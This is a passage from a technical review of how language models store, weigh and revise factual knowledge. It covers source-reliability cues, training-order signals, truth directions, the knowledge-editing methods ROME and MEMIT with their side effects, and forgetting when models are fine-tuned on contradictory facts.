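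Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, examined how a source's reliability affects later learning. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B on definitions, which linked an alias to a name, and on questions and answers about the person behind the alias. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the "reliable" tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the "unreliable" tag never did. For instance, an unreliable definition might say that "abc" was Socrates while the answers described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom.

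The researchers then fine-tuned the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. It later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it appeared even though the model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. The tag made no difference when it had been right only half the time. When it had been right for 95% of people, the model relied more on definitions that had the reliable tag but contradicted the answers than on definitions that had the other tag but agreed with the answers.

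When the tag comes before the alias, as in the standard definitions, it seems to have its effect while the definitions are changing the weights. The result looks like a selector that retrieves a definition's source and uses the definition or not depending on that source, but a linear probe could not identify the tag from the model's activations on a question about the alias. The probe succeeded only when the definitions put the alias before the tag, an order in which the effect also occurred.

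Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some evidence for this in the gradients. In a full network, the overlap between two examples' gradients plays the role that the overlap between representations played in the toy case of Pluto and Neptune. Before the model trained on the new definitions, the gradients of those with the reliable tag were already more closely aligned with the gradients of the matching answers. Learning such a definition would therefore also improve the answers more. The explanation is incomplete, because in one test the model learned aliases with a completely new tag better than those with the reliable one.

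### When the network learned something

Language models may also have a cue that is not in the text, namely when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about 16,000 people under random aliases. They split the aliases into six groups and trained the model on one group after another. They then recorded its activations for a new kind of question about each alias. The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A probe distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, including for aliases the probe had not been trained on.

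A group's position on the line mainly reflected how recently the model had trained on it. When the model trained on an early group again, that group moved to the recent end, and longer training on a group also moved it that way. The order persisted through further training. After 30 more passes through a mixture of all six groups, which did not reward keeping them apart, a new probe still reached about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a similar model trained in two stages, further fine-tuning taught the model to name the stage in which it had learned an alias, with about 80% accuracy.

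None of the facts in these groups contradicted one another, so the experiment does not show that a model uses the order of training to choose between conflicting versions. A model may also be unable to do this well. For a contradiction about Pluto, it would need to track when it learned each statement, because Pluto appears in both versions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a similar case by putting every person in both stages but asking different questions in each. Probes then identified the stage of a question only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

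### How a truth direction emerges

A network can also assess an unlabelled document by comparing its statements with what the network has already learned. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this is why language models have a direction that separates true statements from false ones. If false statements tend to occur together, a network that recognises one can lower its loss on the next by predicting that it is also likely to be false.

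Their artificial documents contained two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute. With probability *ρ*, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. When the number of possible attributes is very large, knowing which kind of document it is reading lowers the network's loss on the second attribute by

*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* ln *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) ln(1 − *ρ*).

At *ρ* = 0.7 the saving is 0.61, the same as from a perfect date cue in the Pluto example. The main experiment used *ρ* = 0.99, where the saving is only about 0.06, but a truth direction still emerged. A one-layer transformer memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches and at first predicted them even after a false statement. True and false documents became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the memorised answer when the first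 statement was false.

Ravfogel and colleagues traced the mechanism in a simplified version of this network. When the network reads a subject, it adds the memorised attribute to its representation, and it then subtracts the actual attribute when it reads that. The two largely cancel if the statement is true, but if it is false both remain and make the vector longer. Suppose the part supporting the next answer has length 1, and the first statement leaves a perpendicular remainder of length 0.5 if it is true or 2 if it is false. After a normalisation layer rescales the whole vector to length 1, the useful part has length 0.89 after a true statement and 0.45 after a false one. The network therefore answers more confidently after a true statement. Here "true" means only that a statement matches the attribute the network has most often seen with that subject.

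The assumption that falsehoods cluster has less support. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place also counts as false. In their more direct tests on Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a statement, rather than two true ones, made the correct ending about 4.5 times less probable. Moving the activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again.

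In the artificial setting, the network kept its memorised facts and added a signal that controlled how strongly it used them. This is storage with a learned selector, but the false attributes were random, so the network had no second version to select. Krestnikov's consistent errors gave networks a second version, but no cue to when it applied. Neither experiment shows restructuring. Because neither version came first in training, a test for restructuring would have to compare how concepts are arranged in a network trained on contradictory data and in one trained on a single version, which none of these studies did.

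### Cues that always agree in training

Several cues may point to the same answer. In the Pluto example, the later documents might also be more formal, so a network could reach zero loss using either date or style. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied which cue networks adopt in such a case. They placed each conflict within a single document and used new facts each time, so the network could not memorise the answers and had to learn a method for choosing between them.

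Each document assigned an old value to an item several times and then a new value once, and the network had to give the new one. It could pick either the most recent value or the rarest, because these were the same in every training document. To separate these two strategies, Liao and Liang edited test documents by replacing all but one mention of the old value with the new value. The new value was still the most recent and correct, but the old value was now the rarest. A network that relied on rarity should shift towards the old value.

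Liao and Liang trained 75 transformers with 26 million weights, using 25 combinations of settings and three random starts for each. All were at least 99.9% accurate, yet in 13 of the 25 combinations the share of documents that shifted towards the old value differed by more than 30 percentage points between runs. In the most extreme case, the three runs had shares of 10%, 48% and 98%. A model's method of answering could also change late in training without affecting its accuracy. In one run, the share rose from 34% to 86% between steps 10,000 and 12,000 while every answer remained correct.

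Networks learned to look up the right item at much more consistent times. Before that, some copied whatever value was at a fixed distance from the end of the document. With three equally likely distances, this shortcut can be right at most a third of the time, and the networks came within 2% of that limit. They stopped using it sooner when the old value occurred more often. With three repetitions of the old value, the change came after 4,220 to 6,100 steps on average, depending on the random start, and with eight it came after 740 to 1,180. Tests before this change could be badly misleading. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last such test seemed to show that repetition strongly favoured a value, although the network could not yet look up the right item at all.

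The same ambiguity would arise for facts stored in the weights. If every later document about Pluto were also more formal, the loss would not determine whether a network relied on the date or the formality. Two networks trained on the same documents could then give different answers to a formal question set in 1990.

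## Editing single facts in a trained model

In knowledge editing, a researcher chooses a fact, such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle", and a new answer, such as "Paris", then calculates a change to a few selected weights that makes the model give that answer. The training described so far adjusts every weight, which makes it hard to tell where in the network a correction ends up. Because the researcher knows exactly which weights an edit changed, edited models are useful for studying how a change to one association affects others.

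### Where a transformer recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on which several later editing methods build, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. For each of 1,000 facts, they ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the vectors for the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In further runs, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 (of 48) raised the probability by 8.7 points.

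Each transformer layer has an attention component, which carries information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the state at each position separately. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model add stored properties to the subject's representation, and that attention later carries them to the end of the prompt.

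The places such tracing identifies are not necessarily the best ones to edit, according to earlier findings cited in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of language model.

### How ROME writes a new answer

The feed-forward part of a layer contains two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming state into a vector *k*, called the key. The second, *W*, turns the key into a value *Wk*, which the layer adds to the state. ROME treats *W* as a memory that pairs keys with values, so it changes a fact about the Space Needle by giving the Space Needle's key a new value.

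Meng and colleagues found the key *k*ₑ and the new value *v*ₑ before changing any weights. For the key, they averaged the key vectors at the end of the name over texts with different random beginnings. For the value, they used gradient descent to search for a vector that made the model answer "Paris" when it replaced the layer's output. A second term in this search penalised changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model would still treat the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

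The last step replaces *W* with a matrix that maps *k*ₑ exactly to *v*ₑ and, within that constraint, fits the existing pairs with the smallest squared error. If *W* fitted those pairs optimally before, the solution is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ)(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ).

Here *C* = *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are the existing keys. Each entry of *C* measures how strongly two key coordinates vary together around zero. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stored in pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text.

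The added matrix has rank one, which means that it moves the output for every key along the same vector, *v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ. Keys differ only in how far their outputs move. For another key *k*, the movement as a share of the intended change is

(*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ).

Suppose *k*ₑ = (1, 0) and another subject has the key (0.8, 0.6). Their overlap is 0.8, as it was for Pluto and Neptune in the toy case. If *C* is the identity matrix, the second subject receives 0.8 of the change, the same side effect as a gradient step on the readout. Now suppose *C* has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, because the two coordinates tend to have the same sign. *C*⁻¹*k*ₑ is proportional to (1, −0.5), and the second subject receives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 of the change. Most keys in the sample have only a small component along (1, −0.5), so an update in that direction disturbs them less.

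This protects keys on average, but not every individual key. A subject with the key (0.8, −0.6) overlaps with the edited subject just as much, but its coordinates have opposite signs, which is unusual in this sample. It receives 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 times the change, more than the edited subject does.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement worked as well on the original prompt, but the true answer was still more probable for only 40.4% of similar subjects.

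Local overwriting is the intended outcome of the four. ROME changes the representation of one subject before it reaches the later layers and leaves all of those layers unchanged. The change works in only one direction. Editing the model's location for the Space Needle does not alter how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

### Editing thousands of facts

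ROME makes one change at a time, and each new change can disturb the ones before it. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which calculates a single update for a whole batch of facts. If the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys and those of *M*₁ the values they should produce, the change to a layer is

Δ = (*M*₁ − *WK*₁)*K*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

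*C*₀ is the average of *kk*ᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective, except that ROME requires the layer to fit the new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimises the squared error on it. With MEMIT, if *C*₀ were the identity matrix and the batch held one key of length 1, the layer would make exactly half of the requested change.

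MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the state that layer 8 should produce for each subject. The update to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current state and this target, the update to layer 4 a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on up to layer 8. The edits in a batch may not give different answers to the same question, so MEMIT never has to store the kind of contradiction found in mixed training sets.

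After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that had not been edited, the correct answer was still more probable in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, scored about 50% on all three measures, which is what guessing between the two answers would give. It performed well for up to 10 edits but had begun to degrade at 32.

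MEMIT's advantage over ROME shrinks when edits arrive one by one, as corrections to a deployed model might. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the score for similar subjects fell steadily with both MEMIT and ROME as edits accumulated, though MEMIT lost only about a third as many of the earlier edits as ROME.

### Facts that should change along with the edit

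CounterFact tests whether an edit leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged, but a new fact often requires other facts to change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the further facts that the model would have to add, change or delete to match the new state of the world. For instance, if the footballer Lionel Messi joins a team abroad, his league and country of residence may change too.

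Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with six kinds of test. They illustrate these with an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Questions that reach the subject indirectly | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling |
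| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same person |

One study tested three editing methods on five language models. The edits themselves usually succeeded, but the edited models did poorly on most of the six tests of how an edit should affect related facts. Larger models handled these effects better, and edits to frequently mentioned people and places caused more logical errors than edits to rarely mentioned ones.

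Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best scores, though these also left much room for improvement. The models could therefore work out some consequences that they missed after a weight edit, so part of the failure must come from how an edit stores the fact. One possible reason is that ROME attaches the new value to the key for "Prince". A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records does not contain that name, so the edit can help only if the model has identified the founder as Prince before the edited layer.

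The opposite failure, in which an edit changes facts it should not, has a simpler explanation. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) calls these unwanted changes "ripple effects" and attributes them mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations. The leakage formula for ROME describes the same dependence on correlations in a single layer.

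### When nobody can say what should follow

Testing the ripple effects of an edit requires a list of correct answers. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that such a list often cannot exist. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both citizens of some third country, and the edit doesn't determine which. The probability that the model should now assign to "Obama is American" is therefore undefined. Even a modest edit can have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in many other places.

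Nobody can list all the consequences of a more drastic edit. For example, if the Moon were made of cheese, either the Apollo astronauts brought cheese back to Earth or someone lied about the samples. Hase and colleagues consider such cases important because a developer would want an editing method to work on a model's core beliefs as well as its peripheral ones. They also point out that an edit usually consists of a question and answer, with no source or evidence. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so.

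This argument limits how much a ripple test can reveal about restructuring. "Pluto is not a planet" could mean that astronomers have changed the criterion for a planet, in which case other bodies might also need new labels, or that they had measured Pluto wrongly, in which case only Pluto would. A network that overwrote a single fact would have responded reasonably to the second reading. But a network that gives Prince and Prince Roger Nelson different siblings is wrong under any reading.

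Hase and colleagues generated noisy sentences from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and trained a transformer on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to give them a standard they could calculate. This model updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. They then gave both models the same new facts. The edited transformer's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the Bayesian model's.

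### Breaking a ring of entities

Nishi and colleagues also built an artificial world in which the consequences of an edit are known, but they examined the network's representations as well as its answers. Their world had three rings, each containing the same 2,048 entities in a different random order. Each ring had eight relations, which linked an entity to its first, second, third and fourth neighbours clockwise and anticlockwise, so there were 24 relations in total. Editing one relation has implications for others. For example, if B is the next entity clockwise from A, then A is the next one anticlockwise from B, and B's clockwise neighbour is two steps clockwise from A.

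The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this world, written as alternating entities and relations. They withheld some facts whose reverse appeared in training, along with some combinations of two relations. The trained network recalled 94–99% of the facts it had seen, did equally well on the withheld reverse facts, and got 79–94% of the withheld combinations right. Its representations of the entities, plotted in a few dimensions, formed rings in the right order. The network had therefore learned how the entities were arranged as well as the separate facts.

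Nishi and colleagues then replaced correct facts with false ones. They measured an edit's distance by how many places the new answer was from the old one on the ring. If the entities were months, changing "December" to "November" would have distance 1. The next table gives the average change in recall for the edited ring, in percentage points, and the distortion score *R*, which measures how much the distances between entities have changed.

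| Edit distance | Recall, ROME | *R*, ROME | Recall, MEMIT | *R*, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.80 | −1.6 | 1.89 |
| 2 | −67.0 | 21.93 | −58.0 | 8.58 |
| 3 | −77.1 | 26.22 | −67.0 | 9.32 |
| 4 | −77.9 | 27.90 | −68.7 | 8.78 |

An edit of distance 1 did little harm, but one of distance 2 destroyed most of the network's knowledge. The two unedited rings were damaged about as much as the edited one. Nishi and colleagues call this effect representation shattering because the rings in their pictures lost their shape as accuracy fell.

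This was damage, not an orderly adjustment to the new fact. The network could have given A a different clockwise neighbour by swapping two entities on one ring. That would have changed at most 32 of the 16,384 facts in that ring, or 0.2%, and none in the other two rings.

Even when Nishi and colleagues used ROME to correct facts that the network had learned wrongly, recall fell by about 22 points on all three rings. These edits brought the network's answers closer to the data, so a contradiction with the true structure cannot explain the loss. The loss may depend on how far the right answer lay from the network's wrong one. With MEMIT, such corrections lowered recall by only 7 to 10 points. Across the models edited in this way, *R* accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (*r*² = 0.905).

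### Whether the distortion causes the damage

A careless edit could both distort a network's representations and make it fail, so the correlation alone would not show that the distortion causes the failure. In the distance experiment, distortion and errors both increased with the distance that Nishi and colleagues chose. They regard this as compelling evidence of a causal link, but not as proof.

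ROME changed one matrix in the first layer of this network and left every other weight the same, so any new error must pass through altered representations. It is less certain that losing the ring shape causes the errors. An edit that moves an entity further probably also needs a larger change to the weights, and a large displacement of the representations could cause errors in the unchanged later layers even if the rings kept their shape, as in a rotation. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing two changes of equal size, one that moves the rings as a whole and one that scrambles them.

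The comparison between methods is further evidence that *R* is a poor measure of the damage. At distance 4, MEMIT distorted the network less than a third as much as ROME, yet the loss of recall was almost as great. PMET, a later relative of MEMIT, had nearly the same *R* at distances 2 and 4 on the ring that played no part in the edit (6.14 and 6.31), but the loss of recall grew from 43 to 53 points.

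The scores are puzzlingly large. *R* cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41, if an edit rearranges the entities but keeps the overall size of the distances. Taken literally, a score of 28 means that typical distances grew about 28-fold, so most of *R* would reflect growth rather than lost order. But the scores may be percentages, since Nishi and colleagues list them without a unit, in the same format as their accuracy percentages. *R* would then have risen only from about 0.02 to 0.28. Either way, the distances would have to be rescaled to show how much of the distortion is a change of arrangement.

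The small network may also exaggerate the effect. Its state at each token had only 24 numbers to represent 2,048 entities in three orders. The entities' representations must therefore have overlapped heavily, and a rank-one update spreads through such overlaps. A large language model has thousands of numbers per state and stores facts in many layers.

Language models also represent the months as a ring, and Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to edit month arithmetic in a released model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. For example, they changed the answer for eight months after January from September to August, July or June, which are 1, 2 and 3 months from the correct answer. They made 36 edits at each distance, covering all twelve starting months and intervals of eight, nine and ten months. As the distance grew, the ring in layer 19 became more distorted, and accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a general test of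 knowledge and reasoning, declined gradually.

This follows the same trend as the small network but lacks its sharp jump between distances 1 and 2. The evidence is also weaker, because it consists of pictures and distances for twelve points, in a layer chosen because the ring first appeared clearly there. The benchmark covers far more than months, so the decline could come from wider damage to the edited layers, with the broken ring as only one sign of it. Nishi and colleagues found a similar distortion in Mamba 2.8B, which has a different design, but could not run the benchmark on it.

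They also tested an arrangement that was not a ring, by reassigning 25 cities to other countries. On average, assigning a city to the country furthest away in the model's representation space caused 15% more distortion than assigning it to the nearest one. The effect of distance therefore seems to extend beyond rings, though it was small here.

### What happens to the old fact

An edit might replace the old fact or only suppress it. If it only suppresses the fact, later training that weakens the edit should bring the old answer back. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned well, left another 100 unedited for comparison, and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated material. They removed texts that shared important words with any of these facts, so that the fine-tuning would neither repeat nor contradict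 them.

They tested four editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and four kinds of fine-tuning: ordinary web text, short factual statements, classification of film reviews, and question answering. Edited facts generally survived fine-tuning less well than unedited ones. The model's confidence in a fact did not predict how well it would last. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for facts from pretraining, yet the pretrained facts lasted longer. Recall of the unedited facts dropped from 100% to about 80% after editing but then hardly changed during fine-tuning. Tests that only compare the probabilities of two answers can easily miss such a drop.

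How well an edit survived also depended on the fine-tuning data. Edits made with ROME were among the most fragile after fine-tuning on web text, but they survived best after fine-tuning on short factual statements like those used for the edit. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a new fact to that format.

When further training erased an edit, the old answer rarely returned. In one example, the model originally gave "Microsoft" as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and ROME changed this to "Apple" with a probability of 99.2%. After two passes through the web text, "Apple" was no longer among the three most probable answers, and the top two were "Intel" at 25% and "Nokia" at 15%. This example is weak by itself, because the unedited model had given "Microsoft" only 26% and "Nokia" 20%. But the averages over all 50 facts showed the same pattern: other answers of the right kind replaced the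 edited one, and the true answer stayed improbable.

Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing earlier knowledge, but their evidence comes only from outputs, and ROME's method gives a reason for caution. ROME changes one matrix, so anything that other layers store about Windows Mobile remains immediately after the edit. It searches for a new value that makes "Apple" as probable as possible given what those layers contribute, and this value can outweigh a contribution towards "Microsoft" without removing it. If fine-tuning then weakens the support for "Apple" but leaves some of the suppression of "Microsoft", a third company can become the most probable answer even though part of the old fact survives.

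Another experiment by Wen and Zhang supports the idea that pretrained facts are spread over many layers. Fine-tuning five neighbouring layers harmed an edited fact most when those layers were centred on the layer that had been edited, but the choice of layers made little difference to pretrained facts. When they edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th, edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones.

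A savings test could help distinguish erasure from bypassing. A researcher would retrain one copy of the edited model on "Microsoft" and another on a company that was equally improbable after the edit but had never been the model's answer, then compare how quickly each copy learned. The researcher could also apply a probe for the old answer to the subject's representation before and after the edited layer, to help locate any surviving trace of that answer.

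## Fine-tuning on facts that contradict what a model knows

Clemente and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning instead of targeted edits and compared contradictory facts with merely new ones to find out how much harm the contradiction itself adds.

### New facts and contradictory facts

They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, and with short factual statements derived from CounterFact. They first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 facts and measured damage by how well it later recalled them. In the second round, the model learned 1,000 more facts, none of which contradicted the first 2,000. To test contradictions, the researchers added a third round that replaced the answers to the 1,000 facts from the second. For example, if the first round included the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux and the second included the religion of Edwin of Northumbria,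 the third would give Edwin a different religion. A selective update would leave the answer about Darrieux unchanged.

The model still recalled about 93% of the first 2,000 facts after the second round of training, but only 18% after the third. It had learned the contradictory answers almost perfectly (99%), but it gave them in response to only 44% of reworded prompts, so it had partly learned sentences instead of facts. The additional round of training explains little of the drop, because the second round, with just as many facts, had lowered recall by only about seven percentage points.

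Much smaller sets of contradictions also did great damage. Recall of the old facts fell to 24% after 100 contradictions and to 11% after only ten. Clemente and colleagues summarise these results as a loss of up to 80% of unrelated knowledge. Oddly, ten contradictions did at least as much harm as 1,000. Training repeatedly on ten sentences is an extreme case of narrowed data, and the learning rate for GPT-2 small, 0.0005, was at least 50 times any rate the researchers tried when choosing settings for the larger GPT-2 XL. They tested new facts only in sets of 1,000, so ten new facts might have done similar damage. The contrast at 1,000 facts is therefore better evidence that contradiction matters.

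GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, showed the same tendency. GPT-2 XL became worse at recalling unrelated facts even when the update was too restricted for it to learn the new answers.

### Updating only some of the neurons

If old facts depend on particular neurons, an update might preserve those facts by changing only other neurons. Clemente and colleagues added up the gradients at each neuron while the model learned the first 2,000 facts. They called the neurons with the largest totals stubborn and those with the smallest plastic, then restricted later training to a chosen group.

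When GPT-2 small learned new facts, it kept more than 98% of its old ones if only plastic neurons could change, compared with 93% after ordinary fine-tuning. Limiting the changes to randomly chosen neurons protected the old facts about as well, so much of the benefit may have come from simply changing fewer neurons.

Plastic (little-used) neurons were also poor at learning new facts. In a separate experiment, the researchers found the neurons that were most active while a model learned 10,000 facts, then trained a fresh copy of the model on different facts. The copy learned nearly all of the new facts when only 8,000 of those active neurons could change, but about 40% when only 8,000 plastic ones could. The neurons that learned new facts best were therefore the ones that old facts already relied on.

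The following table gives the results of fine-tuning GPT-2 small on contradictory facts. Each cell shows recall of the 2,000 unrelated facts, then the share of contradictory answers learned.

| Neurons allowed to change | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11% / 100% | 24% / 100% | 18% / 99% |
| 20,000 stubborn | 45% / 100% | 44% / 100% | 19% / 99% |
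| 20,000 plastic | 74% / 75% | 32% / 59% | 8% / 100% |
| 20,000 random | 69% / 94% | 47% / 87% | 24% / 100% |

Clemente and colleagues conclude that contradictions are catastrophic whichever neurons are updated. This is true of 1,000 contradictions, where updating the plastic neurons gave the worst result. With ten contradictions, updating only random neurons raised the retention of old facts from 11% to 69%, and the model still learned nearly all the new answers. This is substantial protection, although losing about 30% of the old facts after training on ten sentences is still severe.

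The model sometimes retained most of the old facts but learned almost nothing new. With 8,000 plastic neurons and ten contradictory facts, it recalled 91% of the old facts but gave only 2% of the new answers. With the same number of plastic neurons and 1,000 contradictory facts, its recall of old facts fell to 22%, yet it learned only 28% of the new answers, so learning those answers does not explain all of the forgetting.

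To teach GPT-2 XL new facts this way, the researchers needed ten times as many neurons, a higher learning rate or longer training. This may be because the same number of neurons is a smaller share of a larger model. They tracked the outputs of four matrices in each layer, about 83,000 neurons in GPT-2 small and 690,000 in GPT-2 XL, so 20,000 neurons are about a quarter of those tracked in the smaller model but only 3% in the larger one.

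ROME and MEMIT did no better on the same contradictions. After ten edits, MEMIT kept 96% of the old facts but produced none of the new answers. After 1,000 edits, it kept 61% of the old facts and produced 20% of the new answers. Meng and colleagues reported far higher scores, so these results may reflect the settings of this test more than the method.

### Recognising a contradiction before training on it

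Clemente and colleagues also asked whether a developer could detect a contradictory statement before fine-tuning a model on it. They ran each statement through the model and calculated the gradients without changing any weights. They then summarised the activations and gradients in every layer and trained standard classifiers to label the statement as familiar, novel or dissonant.

The gradient at the model's output shows why this can work. With the usual loss, the gradient on a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if it is the token in the statement. For a familiar statement, the model might give the stated answer a probability of 0.98, so the gradient is close to zero. For a novel one, it might spread its probability evenly over 50 answers, so the gradient is −0.98 for the stated answer and 0.02 for each of the others. For a dissonant one, it might give 0.98 to an old answer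 and 0.01 to the stated one, so the gradient is −0.99 for the stated answer and 0.98 for the old one. Novel and dissonant statements both strongly raise the stated answer's score, but only a dissonant one also strongly lowers the score of an established answer.

This second push lengthens the whole gradient by a factor of at most about 1.4, which is too little to explain by itself why recall fell to 18% in one case and 93% in the other. The direction of the push and the number of steps needed to overturn an answer may matter more.

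The best classifier was right 99.5% of the time when the model had first been fine-tuned on the familiar facts, and 94.7% of the time when the familiar facts were ones it had probably met in pretraining. Gradients were much more informative than activations in the fine-tuned model (92% against 80% when used alone), but the two were about equally useful in the pretrained one.

A classifier given only the model's output probabilities did about as well, reaching 98% in both cases. The high scores may therefore reflect only how probable the stated answer was and how the rest of the probability was distributed, so they are not evidence of a separate internal signal for contradiction.

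The constructed statements were also easier to classify than ordinary text would be. Clemente and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to write the novel facts with imaginary names and with answers as far as possible from the originals. One result was a "Floating Academia of Zephyria" that people reach through the "Cloud Realms". A classifier could recognise many such statements by their strange vocabulary alone. A new fact about a familiar subject, such as the flight of New Horizons past Pluto, would be harder to classify because the name is well known but the fact contradicts nothing. In ordinary text, writers also qualify their claims, spread them over several sentences and attribute them to other people. The researchers acknowledge that simple statements cannot represent this complexity.

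### Forgetting without a contradiction

Another experiment casts some doubt on the contrast between new and contradictory facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million weights, excluding those that encode its vocabulary, on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a home town. They tested it on each person using sentence patterns it had not seen with that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

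They then fine-tuned the network on biographies of new people. None of these contradicted an earlier biography, yet performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the network had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. When the researchers mixed old biographies into the new data, the network recovered more of the lost performance, but performance still dropped at first.

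Zucchet and colleagues link the collapse to the network's confident guesses about people who were not in its training data. If there are 100 equally common employers, a network with no information about a person should give each a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. If it instead gives 90% to one wrong employer and divides the rest evenly, the right employer gets about 0.1%, and the loss is 6.9. The network in the experiment began making such overconfident guesses at the same time as it began learning facts about individuals.

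Clemente and colleagues would class a biography of an unknown person as novel. But if the network already confidently predicts the wrong employer for that person, the gradient resembles that of a dissonant fact, since it lowers the probability of one answer and raises that of another. The conflict that matters may therefore be between the new fact and the network's prediction, whether or not any earlier text supports that prediction.

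A control experiment complicates this explanation. The researchers trained another network on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared more often than the rest. The network got only about half of the other 120,000 people's attributes right, so it must have started further training with many wrong guesses about them. Yet further training on these people raised the share to nearly 70% without the sharp drop. A wrong guess may do less harm when the network has already stored something about the person. Alternatively, training on the 120,000 people may have preserved old knowledge simply because they made up most of the original data.

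### Why the two studies disagree

Training length and learning rate do not readily explain the disagreement. In the biography network, the collapse took a few hundred steps. The range of settings that Clemente and colleagues tried for GPT-2 XL includes ten passes through 1,000 facts in batches of 16, which takes 625 steps. When they updated only chosen neurons in that model, it kept its old facts even after 50 passes through the new ones. The biography network also had a lower learning rate during fine-tuning than GPT-2 small (0.00003 against 0.0005), so a higher learning rate cannot be the reason it forgot more.

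The density of stored facts is a better candidate explanation. The biography network had to store 384,000 attributes, or one for every 115 weights. GPT-2 small had one tracked fact for about every 62,000 weights. The representations of different people probably overlap more in a crowded network, so each update disturbs more of what is stored. GPT-2 small also holds everything it learned in pretraining, so it may be more crowded than this comparison implies. But nobody checked most of that knowledge, and new facts could have damaged it while the 2,000 tracked facts survived.

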